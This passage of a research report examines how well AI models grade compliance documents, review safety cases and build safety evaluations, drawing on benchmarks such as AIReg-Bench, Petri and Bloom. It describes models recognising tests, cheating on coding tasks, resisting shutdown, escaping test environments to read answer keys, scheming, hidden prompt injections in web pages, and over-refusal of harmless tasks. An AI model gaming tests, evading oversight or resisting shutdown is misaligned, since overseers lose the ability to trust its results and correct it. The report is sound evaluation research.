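The experts were six people with legal training, from law students to qualified lawyers. Three of them read each excerpt and scored the probability that it complied with the article, from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). They also scored how realistic the excerpts were, and the median score was 4 out of 5. Ten language models then did the same task with nearly the same instructions. The experts could look things up, while the models had only the excerpt, a description of the system and the text of the article.

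Marino and colleagues compared each model's scores with the median of the three lawyers' scores:

| Model | Weighted kappa | Rank correlation | Average lean | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | 0.856 | −0.225 | 0.458 |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | 0.838 | −0.067 | 0.450 |
| Grok 4 | 0.829 | 0.829 | +0.242 | 0.475 |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | 0.842 | +0.458 | 0.558 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.772 | 0.779 | −0.150 | 0.600 |
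| Grok 3 mini | 0.730 | 0.810 | +0.492 | 0.592 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.729 | 0.825 | −0.108 | 0.625 |
| o3 | 0.723 | 0.809 | −0.192 | 0.658 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.696 | 0.757 | +0.258 | 0.692 |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | 0.798 | +0.742 | 0.775 |

Weighted kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. This version of the measure squares the gap between two scores, so a two-point gap counts four times as much as a one-point gap. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.863 means that its disagreement with the median was about 14% of the chance level. Rank correlation measures how closely the model's ordering of the excerpts matched the lawyers' ordering, regardless of how high the scores were. The average lean is positive when a model scored compliance higher than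 the lawyers did on average, and the average error is the average size of the gap in points, whatever its direction.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was within one point of the lawyers' median on 113 of the 120 excerpts (94%). That is a good result, but the one-point margin is fairly lenient. A rater who answered 3 every time would have been within one point of 54% of the lawyers' individual scores. An official deciding whether to open an inquiry may also treat a 2 very differently from a 3.

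### Why agreement with a median is not correctness

The lawyers often disagreed with each other. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but handles any number of raters, was 0.651. This means they disagreed about 35% as much as would be expected by chance. Marino and colleagues call this level of agreement moderate and too low for strong conclusions. Much of the disagreement came from two lawyers, one who gave much lower scores than the others on average and one who gave much higher scores. Without those two, alpha would have been 0.786, but Marino and colleagues kept them to avoid dropping raters after seeing the results.

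The three lawyers disagreed most about a credit-scoring system and the article on risk management, where they gave scores of 1, 5 and 5. The test treated the median, 5, as the correct answer, so a model that agreed with the lawyer who gave a 1 was marked four points wrong. No court had interpreted these articles at the time, so nobody knows which lawyer a court would have agreed with.

The best model's agreement with the lawyers (0.863) isn't directly comparable to the lawyers' agreement with each other (0.651), because the model was compared with the median of three lawyers, which is steadier than any one lawyer's ratings. By a standard formula, the combined score of three raters has a reliability of 3α / (1 + 2α) if their errors are independent, which is 0.85 here. A fourth lawyer from the same pool would then agree with the panel at about √(0.651 × 0.85), or 0.74. With the alpha of 0.786,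 the estimate rises to about 0.85. These figures are rough, since the formula is for averages and correlations while the test used medians and weighted kappa, but they suggest that the best model did about as well as a fourth lawyer would have, and perhaps better.

By the same calculation, even a reviewer who always knew the right answer would agree with this panel at only about √0.85, or 0.92, because the panel's judgments are noisy. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier. Models released in 2026 are stronger in general, but they would have little room to score higher on this test, and a score above 0.92 might only mean that a model had learned the panel's habits.

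The invented texts may also have made the task easier. Each excerpt deals with a single article, and the language model that wrote it was usually told to include a particular breach. Marino and colleagues found that their early, shorter instructions produced obvious and unrealistic breaches. The final instructions produced better ones, but a language model may still be unusually good at recognizing breaches that another language model was told to write.

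### Lenient graders

A model that grades documents too generously is a particular danger for an oversight body, because nobody looks again at the files it passes. In *AIReg-Bench*, o3 mini scored 65 excerpts (54.2%) above the lawyers' median and two (1.7%) below it.

Not all models grade more generously than people. Five of the ten gave higher scores than the lawyers on average and five gave lower ones, with GPT-5 almost exactly level. *Generative Responsible AI Data Evaluation Schema (GRAIDES) for AI Assurance* (Knights, Conlan and colleagues, 2026) compared scores from GPT-4.1 nano and two people on 118 conversations with a chatbot at Westminster City Council in London. The model's scores were similar to the human ones on six of seven qualities, including relevance and toxicity, but it was much stricter about whether answers were concise. An office therefore has to check whether its own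 grader is generous or strict on each quality it scores.

An office that has measured a consistent bias in a model's scores can correct for it. GPT-4o's rankings of the *AIReg-Bench* excerpts correlated with the lawyers' about as closely as GPT-5's did (0.842 and 0.838). Its kappa was lower largely because its scores were almost half a point too high on average, so subtracting that half point would remove much of the difference. Marino and colleagues instead asked GPT-4o to be "harsh" and "critical". This reduced the bias but worsened the other three measures, which suggests that the instruction lowered scores somewhat indiscriminately. Correcting scores against a sample that people have also scored seems safer than telling the model to be harsh.

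A strict grader also takes up specialists' time by raising false alarms, each of which took up to five hours to dismiss in the hypothetical 400-hour review. An office with few specialists may reasonably accept a slightly generous grader for routine passages and keep a strict one for claims about subjects such as biological weapons.

### A less favorable result

Models did much worse in *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives*, a study by Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani (2026) of Japan's AI Safety Institute. Five models compared the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda with nine other policy documents. For each of 15 topics, such as data quality or international cooperation, a model summarized both documents and scored their similarity from 0 (mostly different) to 5 (nearly identical). Three AI safety researchers scored two of the nine pairs. The models' scores differed from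 the human scores by 1 to 2 points on average.

Part of that gap is ordinary human disagreement. Semitsu and colleagues describe agreement among the three researchers as high, but their published scores imply that any two researchers differed by about 0.8 points on average. So the models differed from the researchers more than the researchers differed from each other, but by less than the headline figure suggests.

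One possible reason for the contrast with *AIReg-Bench* is the choice of models. The Japanese study used open-weight models, several of them small, while *AIReg-Bench* tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, which were among the best available at the time. The choice of models can't explain the whole contrast, because both studies tested Gemma 3, though perhaps in different sizes. In *AIReg-Bench*, Gemma 3's average error against the lawyers was 0.69 points, or 17% of the scale's four-point range. An error of 1 to 2 points on the Japanese scale is 20% to 40% of its range.

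A more important difference is that the *AIReg-Bench* models could compare each excerpt with the text of an article, while there is no such standard for similarity between two policy documents. The instructions for scoring similarity did not define the boundary between "partial overlap" and "limited overlap" or include any scored examples. The human researchers had the same brief labels, but they share a profession and probably a sense of what a score of 3 means, which is close to the collective tacit knowledge that Collins describes.

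Semitsu and colleagues also suspect that the missing rubric and examples caused the gap, which seems the most likely explanation. If they are right, the problem is easy to fix. An average gap of this kind doesn't show whether a model consistently scores one point too high or errs unpredictably in both directions, and an office could correct only the first kind of error.

The study did not test how well models or people find the relevant activities in a document. ChatGPT-5.2 had already extracted them, and neither the models nor the people checked its work. The human scorers also saw summaries and comparisons that the system had generated, which should, if anything, have pulled their scores toward the models'.

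### Judging whether an argument holds

Engineers in aviation, medicine and other dangerous fields write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case breaks a broad claim such as "the pump is safe" into narrower ones and attaches evidence to each. A safety case for an air traffic control system may run to more than 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. The safety file that a frontier developer submits makes a similar argument, usually in a looser form.

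Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, had four models review four published cases, including one for a pain-relief pump and one for part of a self-driving system. The models applied four criteria from an engineering standard, ranging from whether the reader can follow the argument to whether the evidence is enough to support the conclusion. With three styles of instruction and five repetitions, they produced 960 reviews. One of the researchers rated all the reviews, without a reference answer to compare them with.

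The models were most useful for structural errors and less useful for criticizing the argument. On a usefulness scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), DeepSeek-R1, the best of the four, scored 1.9 for structural errors when it had step-by-step instructions and a worked example. It scored 3.0 for criticism of the argument. Its overall score improved from 2.92 with a plain request to 1.95 with the full instructions, so some of what a good reviewer knows can be passed on in written instructions.

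The pump's safety case contains an unsupported claim that the designers have dealt with the danger of delivering too much of the drug. DeepSeek-R1 flagged the missing evidence and suggested adding test results. Gemini 2.0 Flash also flagged it, but wrongly raised the same objection to a second claim with the same label, which did have evidence. In the safety cases that contained unsupported claims, every model missed some of them. The models also raised objections about outside documents that they had not been given, and a reviewer with the complete file would have to dismiss those objections.

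Yu and colleagues also asked each model to score the quality of the cases. The models' average scores were similar, but on individual cases they agreed about as often as chance would predict (Fleiss' kappa, another measure of agreement, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15). An office that used one of these models to sort safety arguments into good and bad could get different results by switching to another. The four models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may be more consistent, but consistent judgments could still be wrong.

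Human experts are not a firm standard here either. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, analyzed 172 objections that GPT-4 raised to two safety cases, one for a car's cruise control and one for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Two reviewers, working with specialists in each field, had scored whether each objection stated clearly what was wrong, where in the argument the flaw lay and why it mattered. Their agreement ranged from −0.024 to 0.442 on Cohen's kappa, the measure used above but without the extra weight for large disagreements.

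Agreement was lowest on the reasons given for the cruise-control objections, where the reviewers gave the same score to 42 of 75 objections, or 56%. But both reviewers gave most objections the top score, so two people scoring at random in the same proportions would have agreed 57% of the time.

Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a small classifier (a program that sorts texts into categories, much simpler than a chatbot) to score objections more objectively. On the objections that the reviewers had disputed, its agreement with either reviewer on the what and why scores was between −0.09 and 0.34. It gave nearly everything the top score, including 40 of 42 disputed reasons in the cruise-control case. This makes it very consistent, but that is no reason to trust it over either reviewer.

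When experts agree this little, comparing a model with them cannot show whether the model judges well. Planted errors, which Margondai and colleagues suggest for testing human checkers, would make a better standard. Reviewers would still disagree about borderline arguments, but the right answer would be clear wherever a researcher had deliberately broken a step of the reasoning.

### What expert review of a frontier developer involves

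*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) shows how much work a careful human review takes. The researchers, most of whom worked at the research group SaferAI, scored 12 developers' published safety frameworks, which are plans for finding and controlling catastrophic risks. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher initially scored three of the four parts of the assessment, another scored the fourth, and two more checked all the scores for consistency.

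The frameworks totaled a little over 100 pages. The researchers wrote more than 100,000 words to explain their 780 scores, which is probably more words than the frameworks contain. For each score, they quoted the relevant passage, gave their reasoning and suggested an improvement. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

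Much of this work seems to be limited by labor. Finding the passage where a company discusses internal audits, or noticing that it "may consider" a pause rather than promising one, takes time but little experience. Other parts need more judgment, such as deciding whether a framework addresses a criterion "partially", which scores 25%, or "moderately", which scores 50%. The researchers acknowledge that reasonable people could disagree about the boundary. They discussed their scores until few disagreements remained, which probably improved the scores but left no measure of how closely independent reviewers would have agreed.

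The choice of what evidence to count can change the result more than any single score. The SaferAI team (Stelling and colleagues) scored only the commitments in companies' frameworks, and gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, which also considered research and other evidence, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. A model trained to match one group's scores would look badly wrong to the other. The SaferAI team also discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

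Most of this review was checking, because the criteria cover whether a commitment exists, not how good it is. A developer could score highly for defining a capability threshold (a level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger safeguards) even if it set the threshold so high that no model would reach it in time. The scores also don't show whether companies keep their commitments. Stelling and colleagues mention that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results.

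The 780 scores are still valuable to an office that wants to test its own tools. They cover real documents from frontier developers, and each has a quotation and an explanation that someone can verify. The frameworks, including Anthropic's, have since changed, but an office could run a model on the old versions and investigate every large difference in scores. Some of the scores may have entered the training data of newer models, so an office that found good agreement would need to run a second test on documents that nobody has scored in public.

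### Missing evidence and misleading files

Some of the most important defects in a safety file are omissions. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) sorts flaws from published safety arguments, mostly for machines such as drones, into seven groups. One flaw is the omission of key evidence. An argument might conclude that a drone can fly safely because the current wind is below its limit, but leave out that the wind is gusting. Another flaw is arguing from ignorance, such as concluding that a battery is healthy because it has never failed. A developer makes the same mistake if it treats a short, unsuccessful search for a dangerous ability as proof that the model lacks it.

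A list of expected contents makes some omissions easy to find. Seven of the 12 developers scored zero on involving internal auditors, and anyone with the SaferAI criteria could have discovered this by looking for the relevant passage. A language model with the same list could probably do this well. The *AIReg-Bench* models had similar help, since each received the article that an excerpt was supposed to satisfy. However, *AIReg-Bench* did not test whether the models could identify what was missing from a long file.

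That harder task depends on knowing which tests should be there. The review of safety cases by Yu and colleagues only partly tests this skill, because the unsupported claims were in the text. A proper test would be to remove an experiment and every mention of it from a real safety file, then record which reviewers ask for it. Such files are already public for many models, so an office could run this test with a few experienced reviewers in a week or two.

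None of these studies tests documents written to mislead the reviewer. GPT-4.1 mini had no reason to hide the breaches it wrote into the *AIReg-Bench* excerpts. A company has lawyers and may revise its draft many times. It could disclose a bad result in neutral language deep in a long document, or define a test so narrowly that its model passes. Marino and colleagues warn that developers might also adapt their documents to the model that assesses them. If a company knows or can guess which model an office uses, it can run its draft through that model and keep rewriting until the model stops flagging problems, without changing the system the document describes.

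## Experiments on designing evaluations

An oversight body that can test a model itself does not have to rely on the developer's file, but a badly designed test can mislead it as much as a carefully worded file can. AI systems now do much of the work of building and running evaluations. They do less of the work of deciding what to test and interpreting the results, and human experts also make serious mistakes in those tasks.

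### From a risk to a result

Suppose an office wants to know whether a new model could break into a company's computer network. Choosing this risk over others is part of threat assessment. Staff then define what would count as the ability, such as taking over a network of ten computers within a day without human help. Next they write tasks, in this case by building practice networks with realistic weaknesses. They also collect human baselines, which are measurements of how well and how fast skilled people do the same tasks. A model that scores 40% is ahead of professionals if they score 30%, but far behind them if they score 95%. Finally, staff run the model on the tasks, grade what it did and interpret the grades.

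This example tests a capability, which is what a model can do if it tries. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) distinguishes capabilities from propensities, which are what a model tends to do. A propensity test might check whether a model deceives its user when honesty would keep it from reaching a goal. Such tests need human baselines less, but they depend heavily on the scenario.

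| Step | What AI systems have done so far |
|---|---|
| Choose the risk | Varied scenarios that people had thought of |
| Define the ability or tendency | Expanded a person's short description into a detailed one |
| Write tasks | Written large numbers of scenarios from a description |
| Collect human baselines | Little, because the measurements are of people |
| Run the test | Played the user and simulated the software around the model |
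| Grade | Agreed with human graders nearly as well as two people agree, given clear criteria |
| Interpret | Summarized results, with weak evidence of research judgment |

### Building and running tests automatically

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced an open-source tool that tests propensities with three language models. A researcher writes a seed instruction, which describes a scenario in ordinary language. The first model, the auditor, plays the user and invents whatever the scenario requires, such as company files or the output of a search tool. It converses with the second model, the target, and can go back to an earlier point in the conversation to try a different approach. The third model, the judge, scores the log on 36 qualities, including deception of the user and self-preservation.

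The saving in labor can be large. Anthropic's researchers spent more than an afternoon building a test of how far a model's answers depend on its written reasoning. A few months later they rebuilt it with Petri in about 15 minutes, though it helped that they already knew what the test should look like. In a pilot, they ran 111 seed instructions on 14 models. Five models served as auditors and the same five as judges, which produced 2,775 sets of scores for each target, more than a small office could produce by hand.

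*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) automated an earlier step. The tool needs only a description of a behavior, such as sabotage, though researchers can also supply examples. A model analyzes what the behavior would involve, writes scenarios that might elicit it, and runs them on the target model. A judge then scores each run from 1 to 10, and the main result is the share of runs that score at least 7. The researchers developed tests for four behaviors in a few days and applied them to 16 models in 19,200 runs.

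To check that Bloom's tests detect what they should, Gupta and colleagues instructed models to each show one of ten odd traits, and hid the instructions from the models running and judging the tests. They compared each model's scores with and without the instructions. The scores clearly differed for nine of the ten traits. The exception was self-promotion. In the logs, the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the instructed one. Planting a trait, like planting an error in a document, gives a test a known right answer. But a trait that a model shows on instruction may be easier to find than one it conceals.

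The choice of model for each role also affects the results. One planted trait was growing steadily more peppy during a conversation. The scores of the instructed and ordinary models differed by about one point when GPT-5 played the user, and by about six when other models did. An office that used only GPT-5 might have concluded that the trait was absent. In another experiment, GPT-5 wrote mostly neutral questions for a test of political bias, while Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than any other model. Whoever chooses the model that writes the scenarios therefore partly decides what is tested, perhaps without realizing it.

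Simulating the software around a model saves time but introduces errors. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) describes ToolEmu, an early test in which GPT-4 imitated the tools an agent used. An evaluation took about 15 minutes instead of the eight hours needed with real software. People who checked the failures it reported confirmed 68.8% of them as real risks, and the rest were false alarms.

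Anthropic developed both Petri and Bloom, which is awkward for an office that wants to test Anthropic's models. Anthropic has since combined the tools and handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, an AI evaluation nonprofit, partly so that others would regard the results as neutral. The current version, Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, generates both the seed instructions and the judge's scoring criteria from a description of a behavior.

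### Ideas for tests

Even with these tools, people supply most of the ideas. Anthropic found in 2025 that models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch, though good at producing variations once a person had framed the task. A vague request to get a model to attempt blackmail, for example, led to unconvincing tests. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports that most of the time its developers spend on new seed instructions goes into thinking of possible behaviors and situations, as Amdahl's law predicts when tools speed up only the rest of the work. The developers get ideas from real incidents, other people's research and conversations with colleagues.

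Designing evaluations is partly labor, since a longer brainstorm produces a longer list of ideas. Recognizing that a scenario tests the wrong thing is closer to judgment. In one experiment, Anthropic's researchers wanted to see whether a model that discovered wrongdoing would decide on its own to report it. The auditor sometimes set the target up as an assistant that raised concerns with the user and waited for instructions. The auditor then asked leading questions, such as whether any authorities should know, so the test measured whether the target would respond to a hint. A judge could still have scored that log, but seeing that the score was useless required knowing the experiment's purpose.

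With Bloom, too, the most hands-on stage is reviewing sample tests to check that they capture what the researcher meant. These accounts date from late 2025 and January 2026, and newer models may be better at inventing scenarios. An office could test this cheaply by mixing scenario ideas from a model with ideas from its staff and asking experienced evaluators to pick the best without knowing who wrote them.

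### Making a test look real

A model may behave better when it recognizes a test. Petri 2.0 includes a filter that is meant to make tests harder to recognize by having the auditor rewrite implausible messages. The developers also rewrote the seed instructions to add concrete detail and make the opportunities for bad behavior less obvious. Together, the changes led to a median drop of 47.3% in how often Claude models remarked that they were in a test. The drop was 37.2% with the filter alone and 21.7% with the rewritten instructions alone.

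In the more realistic tests, several models took fewer drastic actions that nobody had asked for. Anthropic's researchers read the logs and found that this was probably an unexpected side effect of the added realism rather than an improvement in safety. The opportunities for such actions now came later and among routine material, and some models had missed them.

A model may suspect that it is being tested without saying so, which makes its remarks an incomplete measure of whether it recognizes a test. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) instead showed a judge model two logs, one from a Petri test and one from real use, and asked it to pick out the test. If the two were indistinguishable, the test log would pass as the real one half the time. It passed in 4.6% of comparisons with standard Petri, and in 32.8% when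 the auditor had real instructions, tool definitions and code to work with.

These tests gave the target a programming problem that it could not solve honestly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated about as often in the realistic versions as in the others, so greater realism did not change the conclusion in this case. Kissane and colleagues tested only a few models and compared the logs with just 25 to 30 real logs.

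Some situations look like tests even when the materials in them are realistic. In a scenario where the target model could prevent its own shutdown, adding real materials left the pass rate near zero. Rewriting the scenario raised the rate to 15.0%, and adding the materials to the rewritten version raised it to 19.3%. Better materials help more in ordinary situations, and the developer has the best ones. The AI Office can formally request them, while the UK institute can only ask informally.

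### Grading the runs

Gupta and colleagues scored 40 logs by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. The two best judges were Claude Opus 4.1, with a rank correlation of 0.86, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 0.75. With so few logs, the correlation for Opus 4.1 could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.75 to 0.93. The researchers had also refined the judge's instructions by correcting these two models' mistakes, so other models may do better with instructions written for them. Opus 4.1's scores matched the human scores most often at the very low and very high ends of the scale, which matter for counting clear cases.

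Judges are not perfectly consistent. When Anthropic had the same judge score each log twice, the two sets of scores typically had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. As a judge, GPT-5 rated OpenAI's models as less misaligned than the other judges did, though it mostly agreed with them about other companies' models. An office should therefore avoid relying on a developer's model to grade that developer's products.

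In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) measured grading on the four risks in the EU's Code of Practice, which guides developers of general-purpose AI on meeting their duties under the AI Act. They gave 18 models 1,188 items from 19 public tests. Because the models might have memorized published questions, they used software to rephrase each item, ask it in other ways and place it in an invented workplace scenario. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers to questions without a fixed key, and two people independently graded a sample. The table gives Cohen's kappa, with the number of answers in brackets.

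| Risk | Two people | People and GPT-5.6 Luna | People and Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | 0.84 (15) | 0.84 (15) | 1.00 (5) |
| Cyber offence | 0.78 (25) | 0.89 (25) | 0.84 (25) |
| Loss of control | 1.00 (5) | 1.00 (5) | 1.00 (4) |
| Harmful manipulation | 0.79 (50) | 0.66 (50) | 0.71 (49) |
| All | 0.82 (95) | 0.78 (95) | 0.79 (83) |

Overall, the models agreed with people almost as well as the two people agreed with each other. Agreement was lowest on manipulation, probably because it is hard to write scoring criteria that separate persuasion from manipulation. Agreement on loss of control was perfect, but this means little with only five answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to grade 12 of the sampled answers, ten of them about weapons, which is a practical problem for an office that needs those answers graded.

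The automatic rewriting was less reliable than the grading. A person compared 96 rewritten items with the originals and judged that 80 (83%) still tested the same harm. For manipulation, 16 of 24 items did, and only half of the simple paraphrases did. A model's score may therefore change after rewriting because the items no longer test the same harm.

This matters for the study's main finding, that scores fall by about 15 to 37 points when each item's score is its lowest result instead of its average. Part of that fall would occur even if the wording made no difference. A model that answered safely 90% of the time, at random and regardless of wording, would answer all five versions of an item safely only 59% of the time (0.9 to the fifth power), so its score would fall by 31 points. Repeating each unchanged item five times would show how much of the fall comes from chance.

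### Agents on open research questions

Designing a new evaluation is a small research project, so evidence on whether AI agents can do research bears on whether they could design evaluations. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering. The researchers who wrote the two papers judged the agents' results and rejected both. A repeat of one case with GPT-5.6 Sol ended similarly.

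Two cases are enough to show that an agent can complete the engineering and still produce research that specialists reject, but too few to show how often this happens. Even an agent whose work specialists accepted 78% of the time would have both of two attempts rejected about 5% of the time. The original authors also had their own answers in mind, which could have made them judge a different approach harshly.

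A comparison with humans would help most, because the original authors might also have rejected the work of a capable outside researcher given the same questions and time. Still, the result fits the experience with Petri, where the models built what people asked for but were weaker at deciding what was worth building.

### Errors in tests that experts wrote

Evaluations designed by experts can also be flawed. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used set of 500 programming problems that human developers screened for quality. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of them, which The Decoder covered in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. At least 82 problems, or 59.4% of those audited and 16% of the whole set, had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training,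 which raises their scores for a reason unrelated to skill.

AI helped to locate these errors, because OpenAI audited the problems that models often failed to solve. This is an efficient way to find tests that reject correct solutions, since they make a problem look very hard. The audit would probably miss tests that accept wrong solutions, because a problem with such a test looks easy and would be among the 362 that OpenAI didn't audit.

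FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems written by mathematicians, had even more errors. Its publisher, the research organization Epoch AI, released a corrected version in June 2026. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that this version addressed errors in 42% of all the problems. Few people can solve such problems, so few can notice a wrong answer in the key. Strong models could help here as well. If several independently reach the same answer and it differs from the key, a mathematician should look at that problem first.

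Another weakness of tests of hacking ability is that an agent can use the skill they measure to cheat. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a fictional test in which an agent looks for flaws in programs. The agent breaks out of its test environment, reads the answer key and gets every answer right without examining any of the programs. In another version, the agent writes a faulty program of its own, which crashes, and the grading software counts the crash as a discovery.

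The problem also occurs outside fiction. Abdelnabi and colleagues cite an audit in which agents exploited every task on some tests, including SWE-bench, with methods such as changing configuration files to rewrite the results. They suggest that before relying on a test, its designers instruct an agent to cheat on it, with a budget of, say, $10,000. If the agent fails, an honest-looking score deserves more trust. They also suggest planting secret values where an honest agent has no reason to look, so that any agent that repeats one reveals that it cheated. An office with a computing budget could do much of this checking without hiring another security expert.

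### Measuring people

Human baselines are expensive, and AI does little to reduce their cost. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, describes models by their time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks because too few of the long ones have measured human times.

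The shortage is due to the amount of labor that baselines require. If three people each attempt a 16-hour task, its baseline takes 48 paid hours. Thirty such tasks take 1,440 hours, or about nine months of one person's full-time work, not counting failed attempts or the time spent writing the tasks. The participants also have to be good at the work, so an office can't hire just anyone who is available. As models improve, the tasks have to get longer, and doubling a task's length doubles the cost of its baseline.

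Labor is the main limit on this step. A model could help write the tasks and check the instructions, but it cannot replace the people whose completion times are being measured. An office could instead ask experts to estimate how long a task would take, which requires far less labor, but it would still have to time people on at least some of the tasks to know how wrong the estimates were.

### Whether a test measures what it claims

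A test is valid if it measures what its users claim it measures. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young give the example of a personality questionnaire, on which a high extraversion score is useful only if people with that score behave in a more outgoing way. Likewise, a high safety score is useful only if models with that score behave more safely.

In an invented example, an office gives AI agents harmful tasks, such as running an online fraud, and reports how many they complete. Three models each score 0%, so all three look safe. The office then adds a harmless version of each task that needs the same tools, such as sending an honest newsletter instead of a fraudulent one.

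| Invented model | Harmful tasks completed | Harmless tasks completed | What the logs show |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 0% | Refuses every request |
| B | 0% | 90% | Refuses only the harmful requests |
| C | 0% | 10% | Attempts everything but cannot operate the tools |

Only model B has the property the office wanted to measure. Model A is safe but useless, and its developer will probably make it less cautious before selling it. Model C would commit fraud if it could, and it may be able to after its next upgrade. The harmless tasks distinguish B from the other two, and the logs distinguish A from C.

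Li and colleagues examined 40 safety benchmarks for AI agents (a benchmark is a fixed test for comparing models) and found that 24 measured only unsafe behavior. Without a measure of useful work, such a benchmark cannot distinguish a safe, useful model from one that refuses everything. They also describe WASP, a test in which web pages contain hidden malicious instructions. The attacks partly succeeded in up to 86% of cases, but the WASP paper reports "security by incompetence", meaning that agents often lacked the skill to finish what the attacker wanted.

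Including harmless tasks in the invented test would not make it a measure of safety in general. Li and colleagues ran 12 models on four benchmarks. One benchmark measures whether an agent carries out harmful requests, two measure whether it follows malicious instructions planted in its data, and one measures whether it breaks rules to meet a target. The benchmarks' rankings of the models hardly agreed. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, was 0.10, and unrelated rankings would produce at least that much agreement 94% of the time.

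The four benchmarks could all be valid despite their low agreement, since resisting a fraudster and resisting a hidden instruction may be separate skills. But the low agreement undermines any claim that a model is safe if the claim relies on one benchmark and doesn't specify the threat. The comparison included only 12 models, so it could have missed a moderate degree of agreement.

Small details of a test can matter as much as its subject. In a study of scheming (an AI secretly working against the people in charge of it) that Li and colleagues cite, removing one tool reduced the rate of scheming from 59% to 3%. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that a model's answers about what it would do are especially weak evidence. A questionnaire might tell a model that its developer will replace it tomorrow and ask whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent at work would have to notice the same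 news in an email, among lunch plans and a fire safety policy, and could then act on it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young acknowledge that nobody has settled how well such answers predict behavior.

Software can do much of the work of checking validity once somebody has thought of another explanation for a score. It can write the harmless tasks, remove one tool at a time and run everything again. It is less clear whether software can also think of the explanations, and testing this requires a careful experiment. Li and colleagues had three models review their own ratings of which risks each benchmark covers. The models suggested no change to 99.1% of 450 ratings, but the researchers warn that this probably overstates the ratings' reliability, because the models saw the existing ratings before responding. A fairer experiment would have the models rate the benchmarks without seeing any existing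 ratings.

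## Forecasts and expert estimates in threat assessment

Even a valid test does not show who would misuse a model or how much harm would follow. No records exist for most of this, so threat assessment depends heavily on forecasts and expert estimates.

### From a model to a threshold

Analysts begin by listing scenarios in which a model could contribute to harm. For each scenario, they estimate uplift (how much the model would help an attacker), then the likelihood and size of the harm. Finally, the developer or an official decides whether the model has crossed a capability threshold.

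Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, worked through the estimates for cyberattacks. The team, led by researchers at SaferAI, consulted four security experts repeatedly to settle on nine scenarios, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a state. In each scenario, the expected damage per year is

attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

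An attack has to get through several steps, such as entering a network and then moving around inside it, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. If an attack has five steps and each works 80% of the time once the previous one has worked, the whole attack succeeds 33% of the time. If AI raises each step to 90%, the attack succeeds 59% of the time, so modest help at every step can nearly double the number of successful attacks.

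All nine scenarios have a human attacker, since the study is about misuse, so the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents fits none of them. Murray and colleagues also acknowledge that their method cannot cover entirely new kinds of attack. A language model could propose hundreds of further scenarios in an afternoon, but an experienced analyst would still have to pick the few that are worth months of work.

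### How well people forecast AI progress

Uplift estimates go out of date as models improve, so an assessor also needs to forecast what next year's models will do. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) regularly surveys AI scientists, economists and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments). In late 2025 it asked what share of the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, the best model would solve. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%, so the correct answer for 2026 will be at least 33%.

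FRI concludes that its median expert substantially underestimates AI progress. A reader commented that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, while the earlier models had together solved three. Each problem therefore counts for almost seven percentage points, so the size of the forecasting error is uncertain. Still, a result that the median expert expected around 2030 came within months.

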